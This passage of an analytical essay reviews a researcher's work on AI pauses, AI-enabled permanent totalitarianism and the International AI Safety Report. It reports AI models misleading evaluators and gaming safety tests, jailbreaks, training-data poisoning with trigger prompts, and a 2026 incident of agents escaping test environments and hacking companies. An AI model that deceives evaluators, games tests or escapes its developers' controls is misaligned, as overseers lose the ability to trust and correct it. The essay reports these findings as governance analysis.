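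The events of 2026 count somewhat against Clare, because a pause, which he had considered politically hopeless, became a subject of serious debate in under three years. Leicht reports in *Press Play To Continue* that demonstrations for a pause grew, and that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop the construction of data centres. Leicht opposes these efforts and calls a pause "bad policy and worse politics". Another opponent complained in the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* that AI's biggest supporters and critics now seem to agree that companies should stop pushing the frontier until they understand it better.

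However, a bill is not a law, and Clare's main claim was that regulation would be easier to win than a pause. The evidence for that is also mixed. California's SB 1047 would have required safety plans and audits from developers of the largest models, but not a pause. Opponents still fought it fiercely, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. Many AI safety advocates then settled for basic reporting and transparency, which is far less than Clare had in mind. In reply to Leicht, *contra leicht on ai pauses* argues that people propose a pause because they consider milder policies inadequate. If so, Clare was wrong about what at least some of them want.

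### How a dictatorship could become permanent

Clare's proposals for a treaty or a licensing system would give some authority the power to stop others from building AI. His 80,000 Hours article on stable totalitarianism is partly about who might end up with that power.

For a permanent dictatorship to arise, a totalitarian regime would have to emerge, dominate all or much of the world, and entrench itself indefinitely. Clare considers the first step likely, because such regimes exist today and the world is slightly less democratic than it was 20 years ago. The second has never happened, although communist regimes ruled about a third of the world's people in the mid-1980s. A regime could gain such dominance by conquest or threats, helped by a lead in AI, or by taking over a great power or a future world government.

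The third step has been the hardest. The Nazis ruled Germany for 12 years and the Soviet Communists ruled Russia for about 74 (the article has 79). Clare names three forces that have ended such regimes, and argues that AI could remove each of them:

- **External competition.** Foreign armies defeated the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. A state with far better AI than its rivals could conquer them, or frighten them into obedience, and then watch for anyone who began to catch up.
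- **Internal resistance.** Surveillance and lie detection could expose a resistance movement before it became a threat. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on their own people, but autonomous weapons might not.
- **Succession.** Regimes often soften or collapse after a leader dies. A dictator could leave an AI system in charge of the army and police, with many copies and error-correcting software to keep its goals from changing.

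The last of these is the most speculative, since it requires an AI system that would follow a dictator's instructions for thousands of years after his death. Clare acknowledges that technology could also help people resist a dictator, for example by making it easier to share information.

### The estimate and its revision

Clare gives a rough estimate for the next century. He puts the chance that technology will make entrenchment possible at 25%, the chance that someone will then try it at 25%, and the chance that they will succeed at 5%:

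0.25 × 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.003125

This is about 0.3%, or 1 in 320. The article gives 1 in 330, because it rounds the percentage first.

The 5% estimate is the most important and the least certain. If it were 20%, the total risk would be 1 in 80. Clare chose a low number partly because he expects the rest of the world to resist, so the estimate doesn't justify resisting less. His calculation also counts a regime as successful only if it gains a decisive advantage over its rivals. That seems to leave out a regime that entrenches itself in one large country without dominating others, which the article elsewhere describes as possibly the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future. The risk of some permanent totalitarian state should therefore be higher than 0.3%.

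David Althaus, who has written about the long-term risks from malevolent leaders, made a similar point in a forum comment. He agreed that a totalitarian regime was very unlikely to control most of humanity's future, but thought one was considerably more likely to control a significant part of it, with a chance of perhaps more than 1%. He also doubted that other countries would resist as firmly as Clare expected, because autocracies often cooperate. Germany, Italy and Japan did so in the Second World War, and Russia, China, Iran, North Korea and Venezuela seem to have a loose alliance today. Althaus conceded that this might not apply to strictly totalitarian regimes. The wartime example also supports Clare's view, since a larger coalition defeated Germany, Italy and Japan.

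Althaus quoted the article's estimate as about 1 in 30,000, roughly 90 times lower than the current one. When 80,000 Hours posted the article on the EA Forum, it said that "we" had already updated it in response to feedback. The text by then included the 5%, so Althaus probably quoted the original version. With the other two numbers at 25%, the chance of success would have had to be about 0.05% to give the estimate he quoted. But 80,000 Hours did not say which numbers had changed, or whether Clare or its own staff had changed them. Such a large revision so soon after publication is a good reason not to take either figure very seriously.

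### Institutions that a dictator could capture

The article recommends several ways to reduce the risk, including protecting democratic institutions, developing technologies that help individuals defend themselves, and governing AI internationally. Clare imagines shared institutions that monitor where advanced AI is being developed, perhaps with the ability to shut systems down remotely, so that no dictator could use them to dominate the world.

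Such institutions would also be valuable to a dictator. Totalitarian parties have taken over democratic countries from within, and one could do the same to a world body with strong powers of surveillance and enforcement. No foreign state would then be left to defeat the regime. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Clare cites, estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He lowered this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raised it to 25% if only one country remained.

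Clare accepts that the world may have to take some of this risk to prevent other catastrophes, but admits he does not know how to weigh the two. He suggests designing institutions that intrude as little as possible and working out which risks individual states could handle without a global body.

The CIGI treaty shows how difficult this is. It would limit restrictions to what safety requires, and one of its nine possible protocols is meant to prevent concentrations of power. But its safety protocol, which the proposal recommends negotiating early, would put the most powerful AI in a single laboratory under a single council.

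## Lead writer of the International AI Safety Report

Under the CIGI treaty, a scientific commission would have assessed the risks of AI for all member states. The International AI Safety Report does part of that job without a treaty by giving governments a shared account of the evidence, but it has no power over what anyone builds.

### From commission to publication

The governments at the November 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, asked for the report. Clare later told CSIS that views there had ranged from hype to doom, with little agreement on what AI could do or how to manage its risks. The British government commissioned the work, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, and the UK AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. The first full edition came out in January 2025. Daniel Privitera and Sören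 Mindermann advised Bengio while the second was being planned, from February to July 2025. The Key Updates list them as interim leads, so Clare and Prunkl, an ethicist of technology, probably took over around July.

The advisory panel gives governments only a limited role. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists panel nominees from 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. Panel members give only technical feedback, and nominating one does not mean that a country endorses the text. The writers have contracts with Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, and he has final responsibility for the content.

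More than 30 specialists draft the sections, and outside experts comment on the early drafts. A combined draft then goes to the advisory panel, to companies and civil society groups, and to senior advisers such as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Daron Acemoglu. The writers, the chapter leads, the two lead writers and Bengio decide which comments to adopt. Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT who led the section on technical safeguards, told CSIS that writers did not have to accept changes from industry or governments. One prominent AI organisation disliked a paragraph but failed to get it changed.

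Clare and Prunkl worked on the whole text. The report does not recommend specific policies and, according to its disclaimer, does not necessarily represent the views of any individual writer, so its findings are weak evidence of what Clare thinks.

### The two Key Updates

The first Key Update came out on 15 October 2025, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) asked how far AI's capabilities had advanced since January and what this meant for the risks. They found large gains, mostly from training models to reason step by step rather than from making them bigger. The best systems could solve over 60% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software engineering tasks, up from about 40% in late 2024. In a year, the length of task that AI could complete half the time had risen from 18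 minutes to over two hours, measured by how long a human would need.

The update also gave reasons to distrust such scores. One analysis had found that models' output matched up to 35% of the text of SWE-bench problems word for word, a sign that the models had memorised some of the problems in training. On another coding test, designed to prevent this, the top model solved 53% of the medium-difficulty problems and none of the hard ones. So far, AI had had little effect on overall employment and wages. In a few laboratory studies, models had recognised they were being tested and misled the evaluators.

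The second Key Update, published six weeks later, covered how well researchers, companies and governments were managing the risks. Bengio and colleagues found that safeguards were improving but that skilled attackers with ten tries could still get past them about half the time. As few as 250 malicious documents planted in a model's training data could make it misbehave in response to particular prompts. At least 12 companies had published frameworks for managing the risks of more capable models, over twice as many as a year earlier.

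Because every safeguard has weaknesses, developers combine several, an approach known as defence in depth. They train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor how people use it after release. This works much less well for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Such models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, and researchers had shown that fewer than 100 training examples could undo attempts to remove harmful knowledge from a model.

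Some of this evidence, such as the success rates of the attacks, came from the companies being assessed. The number of frameworks is also weak evidence of safety, since a framework describes what a company intends to do.

### The report of February 2026

The full report, published on 3 February 2026, describes what general-purpose AI can do, what new risks it poses and how well people can manage them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the scope from the first edition, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems. They cover eight risks in three groups: malicious use, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons; malfunctions, including loss of control; and wider effects on jobs and human autonomy.

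The International AI Safety Report found that AI agents, systems that can act with little human oversight, could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The first Key Update's figure of two hours was higher because it required success only half the time. At least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, though adoption probably remained below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Safety tests had become less reliable because models more often recognised when they were being tested and found loopholes in the tests.

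The report organises much of this around an "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its effects takes time to collect. Governments that act early may adopt measures that do not work or do harm, while those that wait may leave people unprotected. Clare told CSIS that Prunkl would want him to add that this is not really a dilemma, since governments can also pay for better evidence.

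The writers did not predict how fast AI would advance by 2030. They used four scenarios from the OECD, each with a historical parallel:

| Scenario | Historical parallel |
|---|---|
| Progress stalls | The speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | The discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Computer chips, whose power doubled about every two years for five decades |
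| Progress accelerates | DNA sequencing between 2000 and 2020 |

Clare regarded all four as plausible, which is honest but leaves a government to prepare for almost anything. Before the podcast, he and Casper searched the report for words such as "uncertain", "unclear" and "debate" and found 283 instances in about 150 pages.

### What Clare said in his own name

Clare saw steady technical progress on AI safeguards. He told CSIS that the report's chapter on managing risks was among those he learned most from, because dramatic stories about AI's harms had drawn attention away from this progress. On a 20 February panel, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026), he said that at the start of 2025, testers at the UK AI Security Institute needed only minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to reveal many kinds of harmful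 information. With the latest models, he said, they needed seven to ten hours.

He worried most that companies apply these safeguards unevenly, especially those behind the leaders. He saw some value in differences between companies' safety frameworks, since everyone could learn which approaches work, but thought these differences could become dangerous as risks grew more severe. Companies also have reasons to avoid outside audits, which cost money, delay releases and might leak valuable information.

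On the panel, he said that several groups should share responsibility for safety. In his view, developers should train models to be safer, the businesses that use them should monitor for dangerous requests, and other bodies should track how AI-generated content spreads. He also thought societies should adapt to powerful AI, for example by strengthening computer systems against attack, instead of trying to prevent every harmful use.

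When CSIS asked for his personal advice to policymakers, he suggested building enough expertise to deal with AI companies, investing in better tests, considering transparency requirements and preparing workers for disruption. This advice is much milder than the licensing system and joint laboratory he had helped propose in 2024. He may have changed his mind. But he was there to talk about the report, which governments with very different policies need to trust, so it seems more likely that he was being careful not to compromise it.

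### Keeping up with the technology

In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) explained why they had started publishing updates between editions. Reasoning models were new in January 2025 but had become ordinary tools by October. They argued that people get used to new abilities so quickly that they lose track of how fast AI is improving. Recent gains had come from techniques that did not require much larger training runs, and they expected developers to find more of these, so they thought continued progress was more likely than a plateau.

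Two findings from February 2026 show how well the format coped with the rest of the year.

The first is the half-hour programming task. By December 2026, leading agents often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The February report had suggested that, if progress continued at the same pace, AI could do well-defined tasks lasting several days by 2030. Much of that improvement came within ten months. The trend in the first Key Update was a better guide. If the rise from 18 minutes to two hours had been repeated over the following year, AI would have been completing 13-hour tasks half the time by the autumn of 2026. The comparison is rough because "often" and "reliably" are different standards, but anyone who relied on the half-hour figure would have badly underestimated later progress.

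The second finding concerns loss of control, which the report defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The report said that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks". But in July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had got onto the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. OpenAI's agents had also communicated and worked together before the attack.

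The incident does not strictly refute the report, because an escape that a company can still stop does not meet its definition. The report had also warned that systems were improving in relevant areas, such as acting autonomously, and that tests might miss dangerous capabilities. But its statement about current systems became much less reassuring within six months. Clare's optimism about safeguards is easier to defend, because his example was about people misusing a model, whereas the July agents escaped from their developers' own test environments.

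A faster publication schedule would solve only part of this problem. The report used evidence published before December 2025, so it was two months out of date when it came out and will be 14 months out of date by February 2027. Key Updates can shorten the delay. But the agents that escaped were running inside AI companies, and a report based largely on published research cannot include what those companies have not disclosed. The transparency requirements Clare suggests would do more to fix that than another update.

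The yearly report is better suited to comparing one year with the next. Clare described it to CSIS as a "narrative checkpoint", a chance to step back from daily news and see where AI is heading. That is useful for planning, but governments need something quicker to warn them of an emergency.

### The American decision and other criticisms

Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier drafts of the 2026 report but declined to back the final version. The reason is unclear, and the US Department of Commerce, which was named on the first edition, did not respond to a request for comment. The government may have objected to the content, or it may have been withdrawing from international agreements generally, having left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January. The Key Updates of autumn 2025 mention panel members from 30 countries, one more than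 the final report, which would fit a late American withdrawal.

The decision had little practical effect, because Bengio's team did not need American approval to publish, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all reviewed the text. Still, Bengio said that the more consensus there was around the world, the better. The decision was a setback for the kind of cooperation Clare had been working on, because China had a nominee on the panel and the United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, did not.

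Others criticised the choice of risks. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* summarises a summit panel on the report. A speaker named Alondra, presumably the senior adviser Alondra Nelson, called for more attention to harms that build on each other and threaten democracy, such as manipulation, anxiety about jobs, loss of autonomy and damage to social cohesion. The report does have sections on manipulation, jobs and autonomy. In his foreword, Bengio defends the narrower scope by arguing that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is greatest, and that a new UN panel would cover other issues.

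Bengio has a related concern. In the Transformer interview *Yoshua Bengio*, he said that the media and the public pay too little attention to how companies could use AI to build monopolies, or politicians to strengthen their hold on power. None of the report's eight risk sections is about great power war or the concentration of power, the two dangers that Clare wrote about at most length for 80,000 Hours.

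### The UN panel and the next edition

The UN body is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* reports that it has 40 members from all five UN regions, and that Bengio co-chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, shortly before a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva. The US had not abandoned international discussions of AI altogether, since it sent a White House adviser to that meeting. The adviser emphasised adoption and economic growth.

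The two projects overlap a lot. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* describes almost the same evidence dilemma, and its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. But it covers much more than the AI Safety Report, including human rights, culture, agriculture and the environment. The panel also plans short briefs on fast-moving issues, much like the Key Updates. In September, about two months after the attack on Hugging Face, the panel commented on it. According to IBTimes UK's *UN-Backed AI Panel Warns Safeguards Are 'Unravelling' After Agents Bypassed Test Controls* (2026), the panel identified weaknesses in network isolation, the handling of passwords and other credentials, monitoring, and the training of autonomous systems.

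Because the same person chairs both the UN panel and the safety report, the safety report will probably need to cover the most advanced systems in more depth to be worth producing separately. The UN panel's next annual report is due in time for a May 2027 meeting in New York. Plans for a third edition of the safety report are less clear. On the CSIS podcast, one of the writers, apparently Casper, hoped that "the 2027 report" would have better data on cyberattacks, so the team expected at that point to continue. Clare's involvement is uncertain because the GovAI entry that names him as the safety report's lead writer may be out of date.
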